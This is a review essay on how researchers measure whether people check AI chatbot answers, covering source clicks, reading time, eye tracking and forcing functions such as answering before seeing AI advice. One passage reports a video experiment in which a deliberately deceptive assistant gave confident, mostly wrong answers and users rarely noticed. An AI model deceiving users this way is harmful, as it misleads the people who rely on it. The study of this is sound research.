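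Visits to other AI tools, including the summaries in search engines, predicted how accurate people were, but the number of ordinary websites they visited did not. Yazan and colleagues separated differences between people from differences between one person's answers. People who generally consulted other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they had consulted those tools more than usual. The researchers recommend a second AI tool as an efficient way to check an answer. Their breakdown gives little support for that advice, because it suggests that the higher accuracy comes from something about the people who use several AI tools, rather than from using one on a particular question.

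Knowledge of AI showed the opposite pattern. Participants who were more familiar with AI terms did not check more often than others, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at evaluating what they read. Ranking participants by the number of pages they opened would not have revealed this difference.

The experiment mainly tested the effect of a chatbot's manner. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and half used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis in its answers. Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it increased their agreement with wrong answers. The estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, though it just missed significance. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but warmth probably made people readier to accept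 anything it told them. In either case, a log of the pages people opened would not have shown the effect.

Yazan and colleagues report that most people dropped out after the introduction, and attribute this to the requirement to install the tracking extension. Those who stayed had agreed to let researchers follow their browsing and knew it was happening, so they may have checked more than most people do.

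### How often people look

People seem to check sources much more often when someone is watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT on a video call while thinking aloud. These participants checked sources 64% of the time when they had them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Halfway through, they also received examples of useful prompts, including one that asked for supporting sources. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those they had checked sources. One person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about a Go board until they saw from the sources that it had assumed the wrong board size. In another four cases, people checked sources and still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

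People may check sources far less when no researcher is on the call. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Both rates were below 25% for every system, yet most satisfaction scores were still above four out of five. Twelve students are too few to estimate a general rate, but they ignored most of the references even though their task was to judge accuracy.

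Some systems show a preview when the cursor rests on a reference. A reader may see from the preview that a source is irrelevant, so a log of page openings will miss some useful checks. The log will also include pages that someone opened and immediately closed.

Very little is known about whether people check a chatbot's answers when it speaks for a company, a hospital or a government office. People usually consult such a chatbot to get something done, not to test it, and they may assume that the organisation has checked its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the evidence, found that direct studies are rare and drew instead on 18 studies of similar tasks. All 18 examine whether people rely on the AI, but the reviewers credit only six with examining verification and two with examining scepticism.

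The reviewers treat scepticism, verification and reliance as separate steps, and distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. These distinctions fit the medical experiment, in which participants with the diagram concentrated their verification attempts on the wrong answers, but this did not lead to fewer errors.

General warnings seem unlikely to change much. In one of the reviewed experiments, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice, which fits Knor and colleagues' result for disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot misled a customer, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A customer who wanted to check would have needed a reason to trust one part of the website over another.

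### When searching makes things worse

Visiting websites did not make Yazan and colleagues' participants more accurate, probably in part because of how the researchers chose the questions. They looked for questions on which online sources disagree, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which a Wikipedia page also ranked above Colombia. A participant who doubted the chatbot and looked up the answer could easily have found support for its mistake.

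Aslett and colleagues studied a more serious version of this problem in a 2023 *Nature* paper. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary of its five experiments on identifying false news, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

Unreliable search results could produce this effect. If a story is false and reputable outlets have ignored it, a search for its details may mainly return other sites that repeat it. Someone who reads three of them will have found what looks like confirmation, even if they sincerely wanted to check the story and read every page carefully.

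People may have become more willing to believe any story after looking it up, true or false. That would be a change in response tendency, so the increase for false articles doesn't by itself show that searching made people worse at telling true news from false.

Either way, the experiments are a strong argument against treating the number of searches as evidence of good judgment. A search that returns only copies of a false story counts the same as one that leads to a correction. People who search more could even hold more false beliefs, so a researcher who scored people by their number of searches might rank them in the wrong order.

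This also helps to explain why opening sources had better results in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When a reader adopts what a source says, checking improves accuracy only if the source is right more often than the reader would have been without it. When Theta was wrong and offered no links, participants answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. The links they could open were mostly accurate, so almost any reader would have gained from believing them. But a well-informed reader who searches for a false story on unreliable sites may do better by not searching.

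The official in the small town who opened three sources about the bridge might have found an engineer's inspection report, or three articles based on the same press release from a construction company. The log would show three page openings either way. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to save the pages and check whether any of them could have exposed a weakness in the argument. Yazan and colleagues recorded the addresses people visited but not what they saw there, and they suggest that future studies also assess each source's credibility. Even then, a count of clicks would not measure whether a person can recognise a poor source, which is a separate skill that professional fact-checkers practise.

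## Time spent reading and deciding

A log of opened pages records a source that someone closed after a second the same way as one they studied for five minutes. Dwell time distinguishes the two, so it seems to add information that click counts lack. It is also easy to record in almost any interface.

A log of time spent looks the same whether the person was reading, struggling with a hard passage, rereading a claim they doubted, thinking about something else or out of the room.

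### Times too short for reading

The clearest findings are about very short times and come from educational testing. In *Response Time Effort*, Wise and Kong (2005) studied students taking a computer-based test that had no consequences for them. Some students answered faster than anyone could have read the question. Wise and Kong set a cutoff for each question based on its length, from three seconds for the shortest to ten for the longest, and classed faster answers as guesses. A student's effort score was the share of questions on which they took at least that long. Such rapid answers are right about as often as random choices, which is good evidence that the students haven't tried to solve the questions.

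*An investigation of examinee test-taking effort on a large-scale assessment* (Wise, Setzer and colleagues, 2013) describes the same division of answers into "rapid-guessing behavior" and "solution behavior". The second label is rather too strong, because a slow answer shows only that the student had time to work on the question. A student who spent a minute daydreaming would also fall into that category. The method can therefore identify students who made no effort, but it can't confirm that the others tried.

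The effort score is also hard to apply to work with a chatbot. *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* (Wise and Gao, 2017) points out that the score suits questions with fixed options that people must answer before moving on. A chatbot's user can read half an answer, ask about something else and come back to it later, so it is unclear when timing should start and stop.

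When a question has four options, researchers can confirm that fast answers were guesses by checking that about 25% of them are right. This check doesn't work for AI answers, because someone who accepts them without reading will be right as often as the AI is, perhaps 90% of the time. To confirm that very quick acceptances involve no judgment, a researcher would have to show that people accept unsound output this quickly as often as sound output.

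Experimenters mostly use such cutoffs to remove bad data. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, usually with AI advice. They excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds on at least three puzzles. They also excluded people who took far longer on one puzzle than on the rest and so had probably been distracted. Together, the two rules removed only four people from one experiment and 12 from another. Nearly all the recorded times fell between these extremes, where it is much less clear what a longer time means.

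### Why slower answers can be better or worse

*The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer et al., 2014) analysed tests taken by 1,020 adults in Germany. Longer times went with more correct answers on problem-solving tasks, especially hard ones, but with fewer correct answers on reading tasks, especially easy ones. For more skilled people, the positive link in problem solving was weaker and the negative link in reading was stronger.

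Their explanation is that problem solving requires deliberate steps, which people do better when they take care. Reading is largely routine for adults, so someone who needs a long time for an easy text is probably having trouble with it. Judging an AI's answer involves both, because a person has to read fluent prose and then work out whether its claims are correct. There is no good reason to expect time and success to be related in the same way for every answer.

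Even for a single kind of task, the relation can run in one direction within each person and in the opposite direction between people. Suppose two people judge the same chatbot answers, half of them easy to assess and half hard.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 60 seconds, 95% correct | 120 seconds, 75% correct | 90 seconds, 85% correct |
| Hasty reader | 20 seconds, 80% correct | 40 seconds, 50% correct | 30 seconds, 65% correct |

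Both readers make more mistakes on the items they spend longer on, because those items are harder. The correlation between time and a correct judgment is −0.28 for the careful reader and −0.31 for the hasty one. Yet the careful reader takes three times as long on average and is right more often.

The correlation across all the pooled judgments depends on the mix of careful and hasty readers. Here it is +0.05, and a researcher may well conclude from this that time hardly matters. With three careful readers for every hasty one, it becomes −0.03, even though nobody has changed how they read.

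Rechecking the quickest judgments would also mislead a supervisor. The hasty reader's judgments of easy items are the quickest here, and 80% of them are correct, while the careful reader's judgments of hard items are the slowest, and only 75% of them are correct.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each time with the same reader's usual pace, and by comparing different readers on the same items. These comparisons still don't show what the extra time achieved. Slower readers may do better because they know more, in which case faster readers would gain little from slowing down.

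Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who followed more of the AI's bad advice also tended to answer faster, as the example assumes. Their second experiment is closer to a test of cause and effect, because they randomly assigned people to work with or without on-screen timers. Among people who saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, the timers significantly increased overreliance. It seems that hurrying people can make them accept more bad advice. However, the experimenters measured only accuracy, response time and overreliance, so the timers may also have made people more willing to accept good advice.

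In their first experiment, the group that took longer on average was not clearly more critical of the advice. Without a timer, participants who always saw the advice with the puzzle took 48 seconds on average and followed 51% of the bad advice. Those who received a random mix of types of help took 61 seconds and followed 59%. This difference in overreliance is small enough to be due to chance.

### First answers and final answers

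Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested whether people use extra time to correct a mistaken first impression. Participants answered each reasoning problem twice. They first gave the answer that came to mind immediately, then took as long as they wanted before giving a final one.

In the important problems, the tempting answer is wrong. For example, someone is drawn at random from a sample of 996 businessmen and four firemen and described only as brave. The description suggests a fireman, but the numbers make a businessman far more likely. In some versions, the experimenters tried to keep people from deliberating before their first answer by setting a short deadline, making them remember a pattern of dots at the same time, or doing both.

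Correct answers did not come mainly from deliberation. In the large majority of cases where the second and final answer was correct, the first had been correct too. People who started with the wrong answer usually kept it, even though they had unlimited time to reconsider.

People may therefore spend little of the time between a first impression and a decision correcting that impression. A long pause in a log could look like careful thought when the person had reached a correct judgment in the first few seconds, or had spent the whole pause defending a mistake to themselves.

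These problems contained everything needed to solve them, which limits what we can learn from them about checking an AI. A reader may quickly sense that an argument about a bridge is flawed, but can't know what the inspection report contains without opening it. When a judgment depends on outside evidence, people have to spend some time on that evidence, and it matters a great deal whether they spend it on the right part.

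### Watching the passage that contains the answer

Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) measured whether people watched the passage of video that contained the answer to a question. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, they asked 917 people a total of 8,253 questions about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible disaster. Each participant completed three rounds, each with three videos and three questions. The answer to each question was in one known passage of one video, and the researchers counted that passage as watched if the participant had played more than half of it.

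Møller and colleagues randomly assigned participants to have no AI assistant, an honest one, or one that was honest for two rounds and deceptive in the third. Both assistants could process the videos. In the third round, the deceptive assistant gave confident, plausible answers, about 90% of which were wrong. The table gives the share of questions about long videos (mostly one to five minutes) that participants answered correctly. Most of the figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

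| | Watched the passage | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Honest assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 17% |

People without an assistant could get half the questions right without watching the passage, partly because some questions were general knowledge, such as where the 1896 Olympics took place. With the deceptive assistant, people who didn't watch the passage got only about one in six right. They hardly noticed they were doing worse. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 on a five-point scale whether people had an honest assistant, a deceptive one or none.

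People who watched the passage lost only about five percentage points to the deceptive assistant. On short videos they lost about nine points, while people who had not watched the passage lost 29. This difference is far larger than any found for time alone, and it makes sense because anyone who watched the passage had seen the answer.

But not all of this can be credited to people checking the AI. In the deceptive round, participants watched the passage for 394 questions, and for 191 of these they didn't ask the assistant. They never saw its wrong answer, so they didn't need to recognise it as wrong. Watching was also voluntary, so more conscientious people may have done more of it.

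The order of actions shows more clearly who checked. When participants asked the assistant first in the third round, they then watched the relevant passage for 23% of questions if the assistant was deceptive and 15% if it was honest. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so this difference is good evidence that participants checked selectively. Still, for more than three quarters of these questions to the deceptive assistant, participants did not go on to watch the passage that would have exposed it.

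For 32 questions, some of the others opened a video after asking the deceptive assistant but did not watch the relevant part. A timer on the video player would have counted their viewing as time spent on the evidence, and a log of page openings would have counted it as a check.

Total time was much less informative. In the third round with long videos, participants with the honest assistant finished 37% faster than those with no assistant, and participants with the deceptive assistant finished 24% faster. If these percentages refer to time saved, people took about a fifth longer with the deceptive assistant than with the honest one. The difference was similar for short videos. Møller and colleagues suggest that some participants became suspicious and spent the extra time checking, which is consistent with the sequences of actions.

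The slowdown could have been a faint warning that something was wrong with the assistant, as slowing on contradictory readings was in the life-support simulation. It could not have shown which answers to distrust, because the researchers report time for whole rounds of three questions. The extra time also did not prevent most of the errors. Someone comparing the groups by total time alone would have seen people working a little more slowly than usual, without knowing that many of them had not looked at the relevant evidence.

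### Review time and a 20-second minimum

Researchers usually have to time how long a person spends on a whole written answer, because they cannot see which sentence the person is reading. *Is That Clear?* did this for 540 responses to everyday requests, such as finding an apartment or planning a trip. The experimenters had planted a violation of one of the user's requirements in 360 of the responses. One of these recommended a smart lock with a two-week delivery time to someone who needed it installed within a week. Half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before they saw each response.

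| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average evaluation time | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Responses with a source opened | 46% | 37% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Violations named in a written request | 38% | 30% |

Review time ran from the end of the response until participants moved to the evaluation page. Evaluation time covered choosing which parts to change, writing a request and rating their confidence. Participants who had answered questions were faster at both stages. They also opened sources for fewer responses, but that difference was not significant.

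The quicker participants accepted more of both the faulty and the correct responses. If we count unchanged acceptance of correct responses as hits and of faulty ones as false alarms, their d′ was 0.66 and their c was −0.38, compared with 0.56 and zero for the other group. They were more willing to accept a response, but there is no sign in these rates that they were worse at telling correct responses from faulty ones.

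People could also request a change out of personal preference, so these rates are an imperfect measure of judgment. Participants who had not answered questions did this more often, which would have lowered their acceptance of correct responses. Naming the violation is a stricter test, and participants claimed nonexistent violations in only about 1% of cases. The quicker group did slightly worse on this test, though the difference could be due to chance.

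The experiment's closest test of whether time is related to detection is a comparison within the group that answered questions. These participants named 37% of the violations in parts of the plan that the questions had not covered, but only 23% in parts that the questions had covered. Yet review time, evaluation time and source openings did not differ significantly between the covered and uncovered parts, or between correct and faulty responses.

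Opening the sources could not have helped much in catching these errors, because the faulty paragraphs reported their sources accurately but conflicted with the requirements, which were already on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, the experimenters had also tried factual errors, which the sources would have exposed. Only one person found the factual error, while six found the violated requirement.

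The 20-second minimum makes review time harder to interpret. A response had about 200 words, which most adults would take around 50 seconds to read at a normal pace. The minimum therefore doesn't ensure that people read the response, and it removes the very short times that would show they hadn't. Someone who decided after four seconds and waited for the button would have the same review time as someone who skimmed for the full 20 seconds.

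The 20-second minimum also makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Average review time was 32% lower in the group that answered questions, or 42% lower after subtracting 20 seconds from both averages. Neither figure exactly measures the difference in how long people chose to spend, since some may have wanted less than 20 seconds. Participants could also keep reading during the evaluation stage, which had no minimum, so a short review does not prove that they read little.

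A minimum viewing time can stop people from clicking through a study, but it doesn't guarantee good judgment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed used-car listings to 240 people, with AI advice on whether each price was reasonable. Participants had to view each of 16 listings for at least 20 seconds. They still rejected the AI's wrong advice only 35–44% of the time, depending on how the AI presented it, and followed 68–77% of its correct advice.

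These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.31 with the simplest presentation and about 0.38 with the most detailed one. The task was hard and the participants were not car dealers, so many of them may not have been able to do better. Every group had the same minimum waiting time, so the experiment cannot show whether the wait helped. Testing that would require a comparison group that could proceed at once.

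### Where people look on the page

An eye tracker can reduce guesswork by recording which part of the screen a person looks at. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, gave 36 people ten search tasks on pages modelled on Google's. Each page had an AI-written overview at the top and ten ordinary links below. Participants could open the links and take as long as they liked.

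Participants spent an average of about 46 seconds looking at each results page, including 27 seconds on the overview and 15 on the links. A page timer would have recorded only the total, so it would not have distinguished someone who compared the overview with the results below from someone who read only the overview.

The links also contained 2.8 times as many words as the overview. Participants looked at the overview for 170 milliseconds per word and at the links for 34. A normal reading pace is about 250 milliseconds per word, so on average they did not have time to read even the overview in full, and can only have glanced at most of the text in the links. People scan search results selectively, so this is not necessarily careless, but it makes it much less likely that participants spent all 46 seconds on the page checking.

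In written comments, eight participants mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and some said they used the ordinary results to confirm the overview. The gaze averages neither confirm nor refute this, because a person might need only a second to find the relevant figure. Allawati and colleagues did not measure whether participants judged the content correctly, so it is unknown whether those who looked longer at the result links were better at spotting mistakes. The researchers also removed the overviews' reference links, so participants could not use those to check the content.

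Being observed can also affect how long people take. In pilot sessions, participants took longer on the tasks when the researcher stayed in the room, so the researcher left before the main sessions began. Reading times from supervised experiments may therefore be longer than those of people working alone, even when the task and the page are the same.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about how engaging they had found the search, including how focused their attention had been. None of the gaze measures was significantly associated with their answers. With only 36 people and a single questionnaire at the end of ten tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. But it doesn't support using even a precise record of where people looked to measure how engaged they felt.

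## Making people answer, wait or ask before they see the AI's advice

People choose how long to read and which sources to open, so it is hard to tell whether those choices improve their judgment. An interface can withhold the AI's advice until people have answered the question themselves, waited or asked to see it. These designs are called cognitive forcing functions, and experimenters can assign them at random, which makes their effects easier to establish. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions with a simulated AI whose mistakes they controlled.

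### The nutrition experiment

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. The AI's advice was a list of the ingredients it had recognised and four suggested replacements, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.

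The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In those cases its list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing one that contained little. Participants could discover the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, but not by reading the figures for the replacements.

Buçinca and colleagues compared six designs. One had no AI, and two showed the advice at once. The other three used forcing functions:

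- Participants answered without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The table shows how well participants found the right ingredient. The paper does not give separate results for questions where the AI was right, so those figures are calculated from its other averages and are approximate, as are d′ and c.

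| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right (H) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion (F) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |
| d′, discrimination | – | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| c, response tendency | – | −0.47 | −0.19 |

Forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI on questions the AI got wrong. Over all questions, people with forcing functions scored 57%, compared with 56% for people who saw the advice at once. Both groups would have scored 75% by always choosing the ingredient the AI suggested. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting or asking.

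### Better discrimination or more rejection

The estimates suggest that people became both better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (a higher d′) and less willing to accept any suggestion. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues also point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that these forcing functions reduced reliance on correct advice. The increase in d′ is uncertain, because most of the averages behind it have standard errors of two or three percentage points and nobody tested the increase itself.

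There is some evidence that people used the AI's advice more selectively rather than simply ignoring it more often, though it is only as reliable as the averages used to calculate it. Accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong rose from 8% to 27%. To achieve this just by ignoring the advice more often, people would have had to work alone on nearly half of all questions. People without the AI were correct on only about 40% of the questions it got right, so accuracy on those questions would then have fallen to about 57%, but it was actually about 67%.

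When people stopped following a wrong suggestion, they usually chose the right ingredient rather than another wrong one. General distrust of the AI would not have been enough for them to find it, since they had to choose from about ten ingredients.

The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right. On these figures, they would reduce overall accuracy if the AI chose the right ingredient more than about 79% of the time. They could still be worthwhile, like the checklist in the opening section's example, if following bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

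### Who benefited and who objected

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by their need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They counted an answer as fully correct if it had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. The increase among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing functions may widen the gap between the two groups.

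The evidence for this is mixed. Both groups improved by almost the same amount at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The researchers tested each group separately and did not report whether the gains differed significantly. The high group also had more room to improve, because it followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions when it saw the advice immediately, compared with 50% for the low group. The low group more often made mistakes of its own.

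*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased those decisions, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias. The interventions were particularly ineffective among people low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern in the nutrition experiment.

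On average, participants in the nutrition experiment trusted the forcing functions somewhat less than advice shown immediately (3.72 compared with 3.91 on a five-point scale) and were less keen to use them frequently (3.62 compared with 3.78). Neither difference was significant overall, but both were significant among people high in need for cognition, the group that seemed to benefit more from the forcing functions. Participants as a whole rated the forcing functions as significantly more complex, though not more difficult.

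Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much people like a design and how well it prevents overreliance. Much of their evidence is that people who gave the system lower ratings for trust or liking did better when the AI was wrong. The design may not have caused this correlation, since people who distrust an AI will follow less of its bad advice anyway.

Reported difficulty is also a doubtful sign of good judgment here. People who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right. This would happen if doing the work oneself felt harder than following the AI.

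### What a first answer, a request and a wait can show

A recorded first answer shows what a person thought without the AI. Suppose two officials are deciding whether to repair or replace a bridge, and a chatbot argues for replacing it. One types "replace" before seeing the argument, while the other types "repair" and switches after reading it. Their final answers are the same, so only the first answers show that the AI may have changed the second official's mind but not the first's.

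A single switch to a correct answer from the AI doesn't show whether the person judged the argument well, because someone who always defers to the AI will make the same switch. Keeping a first answer that agrees with the AI also shows little about whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

A first answer is also less informative when the person puts little effort into it. Someone who wants the advice may type anything to reveal it, and their later switch will then look like a change of mind. People who take the step seriously may become attached to an answer they have written down, in which case the interface has changed the judgment it was meant to record.

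A request shows that someone wanted advice, or at least wanted to see it. It doesn't show that they checked the advice selectively, because they had to decide whether to ask before they could see if it was any good. People who don't ask answer without the AI, so their answers don't show whether they would have recognised bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often participants asked, so some of the reduced overreliance in that design may have come from people who never saw the advice.

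Completing a wait shows only that time passed, as does meeting the 20-second minimum for reviewing a chatbot's response. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer during the 30-second wait and then compare it with the AI's, but we cannot tell from the log who did. Because a compulsory wait is the same length for everyone, its length cannot be used to predict who will judge well.

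Forcing functions can also record whether people revise an assessment after the interface has made them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some answered questions about hidden assumptions in its plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

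The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort, but users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Overreliance depended mainly on which questions people received, but whether they revised their assessments depended on traits such as their familiarity with generative AI. A designer who chose between these interfaces by counting revisions or asking users which one had helped could easily pick the wrong one.

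### Partial explanations and the cost of checking

A forcing function can also withhold part of the AI's explanation, so people must work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* reports that people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the complete solution relied on them least, so withholding part of it did not help people resist errors. This result covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether partial explanations also made people reject more right ones.

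Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason why a complete solution might work better. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may as well do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much less work than doing the task alone.

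The experiment tested this using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

In the experiment on difficulty, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Highlighting reduced overreliance and increased accuracy on the large mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference on the small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium mazes too, so the results only partly supported their theory. The gain in accuracy suggests that people did not just become more suspicious, since they would then have had to find their own way through a large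 maze more often.

Explanations written as turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, according to Stanford HAI's article on the research, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* Readers had to translate each direction into a movement on the maze, which made the directions laborious to check. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when explanations were easier to understand, and it also fell when participants could earn more money for correct answers.

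One of the easier explanations was also incomplete. When the AI's path hit a wall, the highlighting stopped there, which made the error more obvious. Leaving something out can therefore make a mistake harder to find if readers have to reconstruct the faulty step themselves, or easier to find if what remains shows exactly where the solution breaks down.

The theory also helps explain what different forcing functions do. People who must answer first have already worked on the problem, so comparing their answer with the AI's takes little extra effort. Making people wait removes the time they would save by accepting the advice at once, but it doesn't make the advice easier to check. If the theory is right, answering first should work better than waiting, but the nutrition experiment found no significant difference.

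Process traces are also harder to compare if people check less when checking takes more effort. Two readers with the same judgment may check at different rates because one has an explanation that takes seconds to verify and the other has a long report. A reader who doesn't check may have reasonably decided that a mistake would matter less than the time it would take to check. Even a quick check may not settle whether a chatbot's argument about a bridge is right, because most readers won't find an error there nearly as clear as a path through a wall.

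### Working alone before using a chatbot

People in the nutrition and maze experiments only had to choose from a list of answers. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a longer task, in which they played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to help deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, including a technical map, a campaign pamphlet and a leaked company estimate, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

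Zhi and colleagues gave participants either 10 or 30 minutes and randomly varied when they could use a chatbot loaded with all the documents. Those who got it only for the last third of the time had to begin alone, much as under an answer-first rule. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and assessments of whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors such as invented claims. The table gives the average scores.

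| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had ten minutes to write an essay, those who had to work alone before using the chatbot wrote significantly weaker essays than those who had it from the start. The group that had to wait got the chatbot with little more than three minutes left, and 38% of them reported making little or no use of it. Under this time limit, delaying access to the chatbot may leave people without its help.

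With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot had higher average scores, but no difference between any two groups was significant. Comparing the two time limits gives stronger evidence that the timing of chatbot access matters. Among people who received the chatbot late, those with 30 minutes scored 3.91 points higher than those with ten, and among people who never had it the difference was 3.01 points. The difference was smaller for people who had the chatbot throughout (1.22 points) and for those who had it early (0.71).

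People who used the chatbot late did not score higher on the essay than people who had no chatbot. If starting alone helped, the benefit probably came from the independent work and not from combining it with the chatbot's answers afterwards. Late use did seem to make the essays less one-sided. With 30 minutes, people who used the chatbot late wrote about as many arguments as those who never used it, but their arguments were split more evenly for and against the offer.

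Zhi and colleagues could see part of how this happened because they saved each essay just before the chatbot became available. The saved draft serves as a detailed first answer. Of 48 people, 15 made their essays more balanced once they had the chatbot, including eight who had previously given only arguments against the offer. One of them asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, then added several of the advantages it listed, in wording close to its own. The added sentences don't show that the writer had weighed the new arguments against the old ones.

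The logs also show that, among people given 30 minutes, those without a chatbot opened an average of 3.63 different documents while writing, compared with 2.42 for those who had the chatbot throughout. The group without a chatbot also remembered more of the documents' main ideas afterwards and was better at judging which sources were trustworthy. These comparisons fit the view that working alone makes people engage more with the evidence, but they are group averages and don't show that opening another document improved any particular essay.

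The experiment cannot show whether working alone made people better at rejecting bad AI output. In testing, Zhi and colleagues found no cases where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so a participant who believed everything it said would rarely have done worse as a result. The essay score measures the quality of written reasoning, which can improve without the person getting better at noticing a chatbot's mistakes.

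### Clicking through the steps

People who meet the same forcing function every day may learn to satisfy it without thinking. They could type any first answer, ask for the advice immediately on every question, or do something else during the wait. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Participants in the nutrition, maze and essay experiments attended only one session each, so these experiments could not have detected a habit that takes weeks to form. The nutrition sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the maze sessions about 20.

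The cost-benefit account gives some reason to expect the problem, because if people accept advice to avoid the work of checking it, they also have an incentive to find the easiest way past a new step. Some paid participants in the nutrition experiment also seem to have made very little effort. On more than 55% of the questions, 49 of the 260 people recruited chose an ingredient that was not on the plate, and Buçinca and colleagues excluded them. Nothing suggests that forcing functions caused this behaviour, but an employer who introduced the same steps could not exclude the people who ignored them.

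Repetition doesn't always make people skip steps. In the life-support simulation, students kept opening nearly all the necessary gauges, although some did not take in the readings. Those checks were voluntary and the session was short, but a log could likewise show people completing a forcing step after they had stopped paying attention to it.

First answers offer the best chance of detecting when people have stopped trying, because researchers can score them. In the nutrition task, people without an AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time, and random choice would have found it about 10% of the time. If the accuracy of first answers fell from near 42% towards 10% over several weeks, people would probably have stopped trying. Constant requests for the AI's advice are harder to interpret, since a person may have learned that the advice is usually worth seeing. Compulsory waits would look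 the same whether or not people were still trying.

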